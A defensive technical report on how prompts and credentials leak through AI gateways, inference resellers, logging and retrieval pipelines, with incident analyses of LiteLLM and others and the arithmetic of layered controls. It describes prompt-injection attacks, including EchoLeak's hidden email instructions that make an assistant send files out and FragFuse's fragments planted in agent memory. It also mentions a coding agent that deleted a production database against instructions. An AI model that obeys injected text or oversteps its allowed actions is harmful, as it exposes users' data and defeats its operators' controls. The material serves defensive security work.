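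The thieves tested some keys within hours. They looked through stored data and passwords, tried to turn on models in Bedrock and created new users to keep their access. Dragos counted tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Secrets from two of the providers turned up together on one rented server, which suggests that a single attacker had broken into both.

In the two smaller breaches, some of the stolen requests had a zero-retention setting, under which the provider promises not to routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. This setting does not prevent an attacker inside the provider's system from copying a prompt while it is being processed.

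### Resellers with logging turned on

Other people read the prompts without breaking in. One inference marketplace sends each request to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers offered models cheaply, turned on ordinary request logging and kept what came through. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and tried each by hand on Dragos's test servers. To identify the resellers, Moore sent identical requests for the same model through different ones and checked which routes led to someone using a secret.

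A customer could reach this marketplace without choosing it. Dragos found a router that was forwarding some of its traffic there without disclosing it. The router's operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that unofficial resellers collect users' requests and sell them as training data. The resellers may depend on these sales as much as on the fees they charge users. The paper also cites a test by CISPA, a German research centre, of a proxy that claimed to offer Google's Gemini 2.5. The proxy scored 37 per cent on a set of medical questions, compared with about 84 per cent for Google's own service, so customers were probably getting a weaker model.

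### Zero-retention promises

Between July and October, systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos did not name, opened the planted links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They opened links in about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero retention. The same happened when Dragos sent prompts to American hosting companies that resold the laboratory's models.

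MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, responded on 24 November to OpenRouter's announcement about the findings. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, reports MiniMax's explanation that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including zero-retention ones, stored the links in security logs and opened some automatically. MiniMax turned the system off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. It found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had otherwise reached outsiders.

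One case involved people rather than automatic scanning. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a link, somebody posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the link's first eight characters. KBY Technologies concludes that the poster was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But a log of extracted links like MiniMax's would also have contained the full link, so the episode proves only that someone kept the link.

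Companies outside China also returned to old links. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, notes that a large American provider opened a link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, Moore concluded that a privacy flag "only binds the first hop". If the bank's contract is with a router, the router operator's promise covers only its own storage. Every company further along the route can read the complete prompt and may have made no promise to the bank.

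### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

On 22 November OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each one provider's connection for one model). It notified customers who might have been affected and said the tests had found no breach of its own systems. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* adds that some of the 125 withdrawals were precautionary. OpenRouter is adopting Dragos's method for ongoing tests, and an endpoint must pass validation to regain zero-retention status.

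OpenRouter had not named the removed providers by 1 December, and published accounts conflict. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* lists Together AI, Phala and Novita. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. No one has confirmed that the three removed providers are the three that Dragos found breached.

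Together AI, Phala and Novita each published an explanation of an incident, and the causes had little in common. At Together AI, a coding agent working on a public GitHub project included a token for a private data store. Someone used the token to download saved samples of customers' prompts, mostly from four days in June and July, and searched them for credentials. The token leaked through development work, which a production gateway doesn't cover, but it exposed prompts that customers had sent through the normal service.

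At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was running without its full security settings and could then read requests as the server handled them. At Novita, a routing mistake sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax instead of the provider customers expected. A similar mistake could explain how a prompt sent to one hosting company reached the model's developer.

Phala's case complicates the argument for private inference, a promising remedy that the company itself sells. In private inference, the prompt stays encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the provider's hardware. The hardware issues a signed certificate showing which code is running, and the customer can check it before sending anything. Miller notes that OpenAI is testing a similar service. The certificate helps only if customers check it and it covers every machine that handles the unencrypted text.

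The bank can take simpler precautions now. By default, OpenRouter allows providers that may store data, but customers can exclude them, and a separate setting restricts a request to zero-retention endpoints. Turning off training in the account settings does neither, because it still permits providers that keep prompts without training on them. Moore recommends self-hosting where possible, or else dealing directly with a major provider. Dealing directly involves fewer intermediaries, but the bank still has to trust the provider.

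### What a planted secret can prove

If someone uses the fake AWS key, that is strong evidence that someone read the prompt, because the key was nowhere else and no legitimate system had a reason to try it. An opened link is weaker evidence of misuse, since security software often opens links to check them. Dragos also considers it almost certain that the attackers copied real customers' requests as well as its own, which is a reasonable inference but not one that planted secrets can confirm.

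As Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* points out, the experiment does not show that all AI providers disclose their customers' conversations. The researchers chose which services and routes to test, so dividing the number of stolen keys by two million prompts does not give the risk for an ordinary request.

A provider that triggers no alarm hasn't proved itself safe either. Suppose an intruder copies a share *s* of prompts and tries a share *u* of the secrets in them. If each prompt is an independent trial, the probability that *n* planted secrets raise no alarm is

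(1 − *su*)ⁿ.

If the bank plants 300 secrets and detects no use of them, it can be about 95 per cent confident that *su* is below 1 per cent. But an intruder who tries only one secret in fifty could still be copying up to half of the prompts. The largest theft that Dragos detected took place over short periods in late October, so a bank that sent all 300 secrets in one afternoon could have missed it.

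The bank could run the same test with card numbers. It issues cards, so it can create valid numbers that belong to no customer and raise an alarm if anyone tries to charge one. If it put a different number in the conversation store, the trace store, each test set and the prompts for each provider, the number charged would show which copy had leaked. The bank would have to exempt these numbers from its masking filter, which would otherwise remove them before they reached the places being tested.

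## Incident reports: when the gateway, its logs or the pipeline failed

A planted secret can show that somebody read a prompt, but often not how they got access to it. Incident reports explain causes better, especially when the maker of the faulty software investigates. Several of the most detailed reports from 2026 concern LiteLLM, the open-source gateway that Wiz imitated with some of its decoys.

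### A filter that put credentials in the logs

An application proves its identity to a gateway with a credential in the request's authorisation header, a field sent alongside the text. LiteLLM keeps these headers in memory while it handles a call and is not supposed to write them to any log. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), dated 18 March, describes how a content filter could cause them to be logged.

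Operators can write their own filters for LiteLLM, and the gateway logs what each filter returns so that they can review the filter's decisions. The leak required three conditions. First, the filter had to return the whole request, or another object containing the headers, instead of a short verdict. Second, LiteLLM had to log that response as usual, which it did without removing the headers. Third, somebody had to have access to the resulting records, either as an administrator reading the gateway's spending logs or through the trace store.

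A developer at the bank could easily have met the first condition. Suppose her filter masks card numbers and returns the corrected request. The trace would then contain the masked message next to the support assistant's credential in plain text. A colleague who copied the credential could call models, and the gateway would attribute those calls to the assistant.

LiteLLM fixed the fault in version 1.82.3. Upgrading does not clean old logs, so the company also told operators to check any they had kept, replace credentials that might appear in them and restrict access. Logging only named fields, such as the filter's verdict and the rule that matched, would have prevented the leak by keeping unexpected headers out of the log. Cloudflare's data filter reports its matches in roughly this way.

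Masking code can also cause an outage. LiteLLM (2026) describes a failure in September at one customer, whose gateway recorded each failed attempt to reach a provider. A developer had added a step that masked credentials in those records, but the way it copied them roughly doubled the stored history with every retry, so ten retries would make it about a thousand times as large. The customer's provider kept failing while a supporting database was also unreachable, and one gateway process grew to use 61 gigabytes of memory. Users received thousands of errors. The bank should therefore test its masking code with both the provider and the database down.

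### Malicious versions of the gateway

On 24 March, six days after the header report, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site developers use to install Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes. The malicious versions searched the machine they were installed on for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, then sent what they found to an outside server.

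The second version ran whenever Python started, even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM (The Hacker News, 2026). Other packages could also install LiteLLM automatically, so a team might have lost its keys without ever choosing to use it. A team that followed the advice to upgrade after the header leak could have installed a malicious version if it requested the newest one that morning. The official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, was safe because it specified exact versions of its components.

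Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, say in *Security Townhall Updates* that they believe the attackers got the credentials for publishing LiteLLM through a compromised copy of Trivy, a widely used security scanner in its build process. They list three weaknesses: every build step shared one environment, that environment held long-lived publishing credentials, and the build installed whichever version of Trivy was current. The scanner needed only to read code but could therefore also read the publishing credentials, contrary to the principle of least privilege.

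This explanation is disputed. Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the company's researchers found a clean version of Trivy in every LiteLLM build log they sampled from 19 to 24 March. The official advisory on the malicious packages supports LiteLLM's explanation. Whichever explanation is correct, credentials that expired after each release would have reduced the risk from a stolen one.

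### What the figure of 2,500 organisations measures

In August the security company CloudSEK published a dataset linking the attack to more than 2,500 organisations, based on about 434,000 files the attackers had captured. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the attack on LiteLLM had harvested secrets from all of these organisations.

CloudSEK presents its figure only as possible exposure in a wider campaign that also used malicious versions of Trivy and another scanner, KICS. The figure does not prove that attackers compromised every organisation listed. Volkswagen, for example, is listed with 2,242 build runs and no secrets.

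The dates also suggest that most of the data did not come from the LiteLLM attack. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085, or 95 per cent, first appeared before 24 March, too early for anyone to have installed the malicious LiteLLM packages. The other 103 first appeared that day. This figure is not a count of LiteLLM's victims, because some of the earlier organisations may also have installed the packages.

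Mercor, an AI recruitment company, confirmed that the malicious versions had affected it and said it had contained unauthorised activity. The European Union's computer-security team traced the theft of 91.7 gigabytes from a European Commission cloud account to the Trivy stage of the campaign.

### The second compromise, in October

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated steps and began signing its Docker images so that users could check where they came from. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that on 21 October its own release system built, signed and published another malicious version, 1.107.0. The signature was valid because it shows only that the release system produced the file, not that the file is safe.

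The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's final analysis. On 27 May somebody put a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM system for running agents in a public code repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the agent system, found a GitHub token with the organisation owner's full rights, and used that token to obtain two engineers' tokens.

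LiteLLM had required an account tied to a particular device to approve each release. Earlier that week, it had relaxed the rule so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the malicious release and another's to approve it.

Two days after the attack, LiteLLM published the account involving the master key and warned that parts of its earlier updates had been wrong or incomplete. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the company had first believed that the attacker copied the tokens from the logs of an internal gateway. That explanation would have illustrated the danger of logging full responses.

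PyPI blocked the malicious package after about an hour and 40 minutes and some 49,000 downloads. This time the attacker also replaced public Docker images, so operators who had been safe in March could be affected. The malware looked for cloud and developer credentials and tried to read the provider keys in the gateway's database. The security company Socket cautions that the code shows what the attacker wanted but doesn't prove that every attempt succeeded. Some thefts did succeed, since Wiz observed the attacker testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after they left the victims' machines, and checking which Amazon Bedrock models those credentials could access.

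The bank would have avoided all three malicious versions if it had installed only releases that had been public for at least three days, because each was removed before then. Dholakia and Jaff planned a similar waiting period for the packages LiteLLM depends on. The delay also postpones security fixes, so the bank would need a faster way to install those, with somebody checking each one.

Limiting the gateway's outgoing connections to approved destinations could also have blocked the connection to the attacker's server. Build machines are harder to protect this way because most of them need access to GitHub. If the March malware could not send its data directly, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the data there. The bank could give build machines tokens that cannot create repositories.

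### Flaws in the gateway's permission checks

An attacker can exploit a serious flaw in a gateway's genuine software without tampering with it. On 13 October the security company Check Point published details of two flaws in LiteLLM.

The first, CVE-2026-35029, was in the function that changes the gateway's settings. The function checked that the caller had a valid credential but not that he was an administrator. According to Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs*, even a read-only user could therefore read files on the server, replace the administrator's login details and run his own code. The second, CVE-2026-59823, let a user redirect the gateway's outgoing requests, which carry the provider keys, to a server he controlled.

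TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* rates the first flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10 and the second's at 5.3. The lower score may understate how much the second flaw matters to a company that keeps all its provider keys in one gateway. Hiding provider keys from callers, as PayPal's gateway does, is not enough if a caller can choose where the gateway sends the keys. A list of approved destinations would probably have stopped this attack too.

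LiteLLM (2026) described the first flaw in April and credited the security company Lakera with finding it. According to Clubic's *LiteLLM : deux failles permettaient de voler des clés API d'IA*, version 1.83.0 fixed the first flaw and version 1.83.9, released on 17 April, fixed the second. Operators who updated regularly had therefore been protected for months before the October headlines.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities*, Check Point's advice includes confirming that users with limited roles really are limited. The bank could do this by creating an account with the fewest possible rights and trying every administrative function with it. A valid login establishes only who the user is, so it is not enough for complete mediation.

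Attackers exploited a similar flaw. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns* (2026) describes CVE-2026-42271, a flaw LiteLLM disclosed in April that let any user with a gateway key run commands on the gateway's server through a feature for testing connections to tools. In June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that attackers were using it. Researchers also found that a separate flaw in a component of LiteLLM could remove the need for a key. A bank could safely have waited three days before updating in April, but waiting until summer might have exposed it to attack.

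### Why gateways concentrate risk

Boris Cipot, an engineer at the security company Black Duck, told Cybernews that attackers may find it easier to target the software between companies and their model providers than to break into the providers themselves. A simple calculation shows how the risk to provider keys changes when a company adopts a gateway. Suppose each of the bank's forty applications keeps its own provider key and has a 1 per cent chance of losing it in a year. If the losses are independent, the chance that the bank loses at least one key is

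1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%,

and on average it loses 0.4 keys a year. Now suppose a gateway holds all forty keys and has the same 1 per cent chance of a break-in that exposes everything. The average loss is still 0.4 keys a year, but the bank has a 99 per cent chance of losing none and a 1 per cent chance of losing all forty.

The bank may prefer the second arrangement, because one specialist team can probably protect a gateway better than forty teams can each protect a key. But attackers will put more effort into breaking into a gateway that holds forty keys, and a break-in also gives them access to live prompts. The bank can limit the damage by running separate gateways for its most sensitive applications and having the provider cap spending on each key.

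An attacker who controls the gateway can also turn off the content filter, change the logging settings or read prompts before the filter masks them. The bank therefore cannot rely on the gateway's records to find out what happened. It should send a copy of the gateway's administrative log to a system that the gateway's administrators cannot alter, and let the gateway add entries there but not delete them.

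### An intermediary that left its records open

Companies that buy access to models through an outside intermediary also give it copies of their prompts. 302.ai, a Hong Kong service, gives customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others through one account. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the company left a cloud storage area containing 17.6 million files open to the public. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs with users' prompts and the models' replies.

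Some logs included birth dates, contact details and home addresses. Others came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, so 302.ai was storing the conversations of people who had never heard of it. The researchers found the files on 2 August and notified the company on 11 August. They observed that the storage was closed on 8 September.

302.ai could have prevented this storage misconfiguration by blocking public access, and shorter retention would have reduced the damage. A customer's own gateway could also have helped, because prompts would have passed through it before reaching the intermediary. If the bank had used 302.ai, a working filter at its gateway would have kept most typed card numbers out of those chat logs.

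The filter would have done little to protect the rest of the data. Images, video and audio made up almost all of the 22.72 terabytes exposed, and many gateway filters inspect only text. Some of the documents also appeared to be private files that users had uploaded for analysis. The bank can protect such material mainly through its choice of supplier and its limits on what employees may upload.

### Failures inside the retrieval pipeline

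Sensitive text can also leak from the database that an assistant searches. In 2024 Naphtali Deutsch, a researcher at Legit Security, scanned the internet for AI software and found about 30 vector databases that anyone could use without logging in. Dark Reading's *Hundreds of LLM Servers Expose Corporate, Health & Other Online Data* (2024) reports that the databases contained private emails, customers' financial information and patient records used by a medical chatbot.

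These databases had no protection against strangers. A model gateway would not have helped, because a visitor could query them without calling a model. Requiring a login and keeping the databases off the public internet would have kept strangers out. Deutsch also warned that outsiders could change or delete the stored data. At the bank, an intruder could alter the refund page, and the assistant would quote the false version to customers.

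Deutsch found another 438 servers running Flowise, a tool for building language-model applications. They had passwords, but he could get in through a known flaw that an update would have fixed. The servers held provider keys and keys to other vector databases.

The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot differed in that the assistant had legitimate access to everything involved. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails and company files. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could exploit this by sending an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, the instructions could make it send information from the employee's other files to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

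A permission check would have allowed this because the employee was entitled to read both the email and the files. A gateway filter might not have recognised the instructions. The mail system could identify the email as coming from outside the company, so a label like those in FIDES could have stopped it from influencing any action that sent data out. A simpler control, which works even if the label is missing, is to stop the application from automatically contacting outside addresses when it displays an answer.

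### Known flaws and confirmed thefts

News reports often describe a flaw, an exposure and a theft in similar language. The evidence for these incidents differs a great deal:

| Incident | What is established | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's header leak | Credentials could enter logs and traces under three conditions | Whether anyone misused one |
| March packages | Attackers published malware, and Mercor reported unauthorised activity | How many organisations lost secrets through LiteLLM |
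| Check Point's two flaws | An ordinary user could take over the gateway or obtain its keys | Whether any attacker did so before the fixes |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Attackers exploited it | Who the victims were and what they lost |
| October release | Attackers stole AWS credentials and tested them | How many of the 49,000 downloads led to a theft |
| 302.ai | Anyone could read the files | Whether anyone other than the researchers did |
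| Open vector databases | Anyone could read the data | How many visitors copied or changed it |
| EchoLeak | Researchers showed that the attack worked | Whether anyone used it before the fix |

The bank should respond to these differently. After a confirmed theft, it has to replace every credential the malware could reach. After a flaw is disclosed, updating the software and checking the logs for signs that someone exploited it may be enough. With an exposure like 302.ai's, the customer usually cannot inspect the logs itself, so it is safer to assume somebody copied the files.

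The failure rate of gateways cannot be calculated from these cases without knowing how many gateways are in use. For LiteLLM, the published figures are download counts. Infosecurity Magazine reports almost 100,000 a month, while Cybernews reports 97 million. The larger figure is consistent with Socket's estimate of about 23 million a week. But automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so the number of organisations running LiteLLM could not be worked out even from an accurate total.

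The number of failures is just as uncertain, because many go unnoticed. According to SOCRadar, engineers discovered the March malware only because a mistake in its code overloaded their machines. Companies also differ in how much they publish. LiteLLM's code is public and the company has written openly about its mistakes, so it appears in far more reports than a private gateway would. A competitor with no published incidents may be safer, or it may have had incidents that it didn't disclose.

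## How the case for several layers is argued, and what it assumes

LiteLLM's incidents show that a gateway can fail through no fault of the company using it. The standard answer is defence in depth, which means using several controls so that the failure of one does not alone cause harm. Supporters usually justify it with arithmetic that assumes the controls fail for different reasons and all act on the copy of the data that is at risk.

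### When two filters miss the same card numbers

Suppose the bank runs two filters on its prompts, and each misses 10 per cent of card numbers. If their misses are independent, 1 per cent of the numbers get past both (0.10 × 0.10). If the second filter misses half of the numbers the first missed, 5 per cent get past both (0.10 × 0.50). In both cases, each filter would have 90 per cent recall when tested alone, so separate tests cannot show which case applies.

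If *m* is the first filter's miss rate and *c* is the share of those missed numbers that the second filter also misses, then

share that gets past both = *m* × *c*.

If two filters each miss 10 per cent of the messages they should catch, the share that both miss can be anything from 0 to 10 per cent. The bank can measure that share by running both filters on the same labelled messages and counting the ones that both miss.

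Filters miss some of the same messages partly because some messages are harder to catch than others. Suppose that out of 1,000 customers, 900 type their card numbers normally and 100 split them across lines or spell out some digits. Each of two filters misses 2 per cent of the normal numbers and 82 per cent of the odd ones, or 100 numbers in total. Even if the filters' errors are independent within each group, about 68 numbers will get past both (900 × 0.02² + 100 × 0.82²), whereas multiplying their overall miss rates of 10 per cent would give only 10.

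Language can also cause two filters to miss the same inputs. Hsu and Berlin found that, in Hindi, Cisco's detector missed 35 per cent of numbers and NVIDIA's missed 59 per cent. If those misses were independent, 21 per cent of numbers would get past both. The real figure could be higher if both detectors tended to fail on the same sentences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that two filters trained on English may both fail to read Telugu written in Latin letters. It also warns that a judge model from the same provider as the assistant may be vulnerable to the same attack.

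There is some evidence that filters built on language models fail together. Baracaldo describes FragFuse, an attack that splits a forbidden instruction into pieces and hides them among harmless text in an agent's long-term memory. The attack defeated three separate systems that use language models to control what agents may do. It also defeated agents that had the access rules in their prompts.

*Cross-model OWASP LLM benchmark* (Bouchard, 2026) provides a less convincing result. It tested six leading models on 337 attack prompts, and 197 of the prompts, or 58 per cent, got past all six. The models may share weaknesses, but six models that each missed 91 per cent of attacks independently would produce the same figure. Distinguishing the two explanations requires comparing the joint result with each model's own miss rate.

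The bank should therefore choose filters that work differently. A pattern with a checksum and a model that uses the surrounding words will probably miss fewer of the same cases than two sets of patterns would. Baracaldo advises against using a model to guard itself, and counts a model, its safety training and the rules in its prompt as a single layer.

### Which attacks each layer can affect

Layers also have to be able to act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* illustrates this with a model that uses hypothetical miss rates rather than measured ones. The table shows the share of attempts that succeed as the number of layers increases.

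| Layers in place | Malicious instruction from the user | Malicious instruction in a retrieved document | Request for a forbidden document |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Plus a filter on the user's input | 12% | 76% | 100% |
| Plus a filter on the answer | 6% | 42% | 100% |

The input filter does little about instructions in retrieved documents because it never receives those documents. No filter in the model affects requests for forbidden documents, but adding a permission check on each document reduces their success rate to 2 per cent. If only an isolated language model without tools reads outside text, the success rate of instructions hidden in that text falls from 42 to 4.2 per cent. These percentages are not estimates for real products, but they show why a company should identify which controls can affect a given risk before it multiplies their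 miss rates.

### Counting every copy

The same reasoning applies to copies of data. If 1,000 requests to the bank's assistant each contain one card number and the gateway filter misses 5 per cent of them, the provider receives 50 card numbers. The application's unmasked trace still holds all 1,000, as does any log that records the original requests.

The next table compares ways of adding to that filter, assuming that misses are independent and each new detector misses 10 per cent.

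| Added to the gateway filter | Provider | Trace | Log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,050 |
| A second gateway filter | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,005 |
| Masking in the trace | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| Masking in the trace, and logging only filtered text | 50 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Truncating the number when the message arrives | 5 | 100 | 100 | 205 |

The second gateway filter removes 90 per cent of the numbers that reached the provider but only 2 per cent of all copies. Masking the trace removes 44 per cent of all copies, although its detector is no better. Truncation at the start does almost as well as two separate controls further along, and it also protects the conversation store, which the table omits.

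In general, the expected number of exposed copies is

*E* = *N* × Σ (*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₖ),

where *N* is the number of requests and the sum runs over every place that keeps a copy. The values in brackets are the miss rates of the controls on the path to that place. A place with no control on its path contributes 1. If the controls share misses, each rate after the first has to be the share missed among the numbers that earlier controls also missed. In the last row of the table, for example, up to 50 numbers could reach the provider if the truncation rule and the gateway filter failed on the same messages.

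The formula treats every copy as equally harmful. A bank might reasonably give more weight to a trace that hundreds of developers can read for 90 days than to a log that two administrators can read for a week.

The result also depends on a complete list of copies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists eight kinds of stored data in these systems and identifies two that companies often forget. One is the provider's temporary cache of prompts, which companies cannot inspect and can control only by contract. The other is a semantic cache, which saves answers and reuses them when someone asks nearly the same question. If the bank's cache kept an answer about one customer's hotel charge, it could show that answer to another customer without calling the model again.

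### What official and professional guidance recommends

The latest edition of OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, published in August, is the first to use incident data in its ranking (OWASP, 2026). According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote by practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking. The other quarter comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

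Prompt injection ranked first mainly because of the expert vote. The incident data alone would have left it out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says companies work hard to prevent these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if victims failed to recognise attacks or kept them private.

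The evidence is better for sensitive information disclosure, which ranks second, because the vote and the incidents agree. Versa Networks' *The New OWASP GenAI Top 10 and Why Network Security Matters* notes that OWASP includes logs, monitoring data, embeddings, retrieved data and tool arguments among the places where such information can leak. OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* has separate entries for excessive monitoring data, vector stores and unapproved AI use. These lists cover most of the places where the bank would have copies of the card number.

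Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, rose from sixth place to third, with support from both the vote and the data. The vote and the data differed most on misinformation. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data, so it rose only from ninth to seventh. The bank's assistant might misread a date and refund the wrong charge without any attacker involved. A check in the payment system would help against both risks.

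OWASP mainly advises designing the system so that "when the model is fooled – and it will be – nothing important breaks". Incident counts can show which failures are common, but not which controls would have prevented them, so this recommendation is expert judgement too. Controlled tests such as Costa and colleagues' do support it, though systems with the controls completed fewer tasks.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice for a different reason. In December 2025 its technical director for platforms research, David C, compared prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form, and developers can prevent it by making the database treat whatever arrives in the form as data. A language model has no equivalent separation between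 instructions and data, because it predicts the next token from all the text in its prompt. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever find as complete a remedy for prompt injection.

That forecast comes from reasoning about how current models work. David C concludes that fixed limits on what a system can do matter more than attempts to keep malicious text out. David C is also wary of filters that look for known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. One rule in the article is that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. The bank's assistant would then be unable to issue a refund after reading a hotel's message. If the bank cannot accept the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

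David C also suggests that companies may need to log the model's full input and output, along with failed tool calls that could reveal an attacker's early attempts. In the copy-by-copy calculation, such a log adds another 1,000 card numbers. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's *Artificial intelligence sensitive information disclosure* recommends recording who asked, which sources the system used and what it returned, without letting the log become a new leak. For agents, the OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends redacting action parameters as required and storing the records where the agent cannot change them.

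*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a compromise in which the company keeps the structure of every request, with hashes in place of the text. It keeps the full text only if the system refused the request or sent it for review, or if someone saved the answer, passed it on or relied on it. This would probably satisfy most investigators, although an attack the system missed might leave only hashes.

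NIST's guidance on AI security is less settled. In December 2025 it issued a preliminary draft of its *Cyber AI Profile*, which covers securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence and protecting against attacks that use AI. The roadmap in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (May 2026) planned an initial public draft and another workshop before the final version. NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, but the discussion draft it released in January 2026 covered predictive AI. For now, the bank can get more specific help from NIST's 2020 guide to zero trust. The guide advises placing checks close to each resource, which supports using several layers rather than one.

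### Gateway-first, application-first and combined designs

Vendrell Farreny and colleagues argue for starting with a central gateway. They accept that it would be unnecessary if every application were perfectly secure, but argue that developers often put functionality and deadlines ahead of security. They also point to attacks spread over a conversation in which each message appears harmless. A central check that stores the session history can look for the pattern. Without one, each of the bank's forty teams would have to build its own way to store that history. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues work for a vendor, but PayPal's experience before it had a gateway supports their point that security varies between applications.

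Errico and colleagues add a reason that concerns employees more than developers. The Model Context Protocol lets people connect tools to an assistant without an engineer reviewing the combination. An agent becomes dangerous when it can read private data, receive text from outsiders and send information out. An employee might create this combination by connecting three tools that each seem harmless. The operator of one tool cannot detect the combination, but a gateway that handles all three can.

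David C comes closest to the application-first position, treating prompt injection as a risk to manage through design and warning that no product can remove it. The application and the systems behind it hold the account and permission data and carry out the actions. Baracaldo gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Ordinary database permissions could have prevented this, whatever the agent had read or decided. But someone has to set those permissions correctly in every application.

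Baracaldo's design combines the two positions by managing rules centrally and enforcing them at many points. Rules about personal data apply to prompts and tools, for example, while others govern an agent's memory or the country where a system runs. Central management also helps staff find conflicts between rules, such as when one forbids an agent to send email and another requires it to alert an emergency contact. But Baracaldo considers such conflicts an unsolved problem and says that existing tools each handle only some kinds of rule, so the bank would have to assemble this design from several products.

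The combined position has the best support, because neither the gateway nor the application is on the path to every copy and every action. The three camps disagree more about what to build first than about the final design. A bank whose applications all hold their own provider keys would gain most quickly from a gateway. But its refund tool needs a check in the payment system before any customer uses the tool, whether or not the gateway is ready.

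### Objections to adding layers

Every filter that can refuse a request adds false alarms. These do much less harm when the added layers protect different copies of the data. If trace masking removes an order reference by mistake, a developer loses a detail but the customer still gets an answer.

Masking a trace also need not delay the customer's answer, because software can do it after she has received the answer. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues propose measuring delay by comparing the 95th-percentile response time with and without their firewall. Their measurement ends when the model begins its answer, so a company that filters answers would need to measure the delay from filtering separately.

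Adding software gives attackers more to attack, and this danger is harder to dismiss after the LiteLLM compromises. In the earlier example, the second gateway filter reduced the share of numbers reaching the provider from 5 to 0.5 per cent, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. Suppose that filter is an outside service that stores the text it checks and has a 5 per cent chance each year of a breach exposing the whole year's numbers. On average, it would expose more numbers than it protected, and it is worse for a thief to have the numbers than for the provider to have them. The bank can reduce this risk by choosing layers that store nothing and hold no keys. For instance, a masking function inside the application handles text that the application already has.

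Several layers can also leave nobody responsible for the whole. *The AI Observability Leak* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes this problem with traces. Lawyers handle the contracts, the security team classifies the data, and engineers write the settings that decide which fields leave the company, but nobody checks that the three agree. This is one blogger's account, though it resembles the case of LiteLLM's unrevoked master key. The usual remedy is to give each risk a single owner with the authority to demand changes from the teams that run the individual tools.

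The most serious objection to using several layers is that they can create false confidence, partly because it is easy to overestimate their combined effect. If three filters each missed 10 per cent of card numbers independently, they would together let through one in 1,000. In the earlier example with oddly typed numbers, they would let through about 55 in 1,000, and the third filter would catch only 13 of the 68 that got past the first two. Managers who believed the lower figure might decide that truncating the numbers was unnecessary. The bank can guard against this by sending test numbers through all its layers together and reporting how many get through, though the test will cover only the ways of typing a number that its testers thought of.

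The table below applies this reasoning to the bank. Where possible, the second control fails for different reasons from the main one.

| Risk | Main control | Second control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model provider receives a card number | Truncate the number when the message arrives | Gateway filter | Support assistant team |
| The conversation store keeps the number | Truncate before saving | Short retention | Support assistant team |
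| The trace keeps the number | Mask before export | Mask again on arrival, and drop traces if masking fails | Monitoring team |
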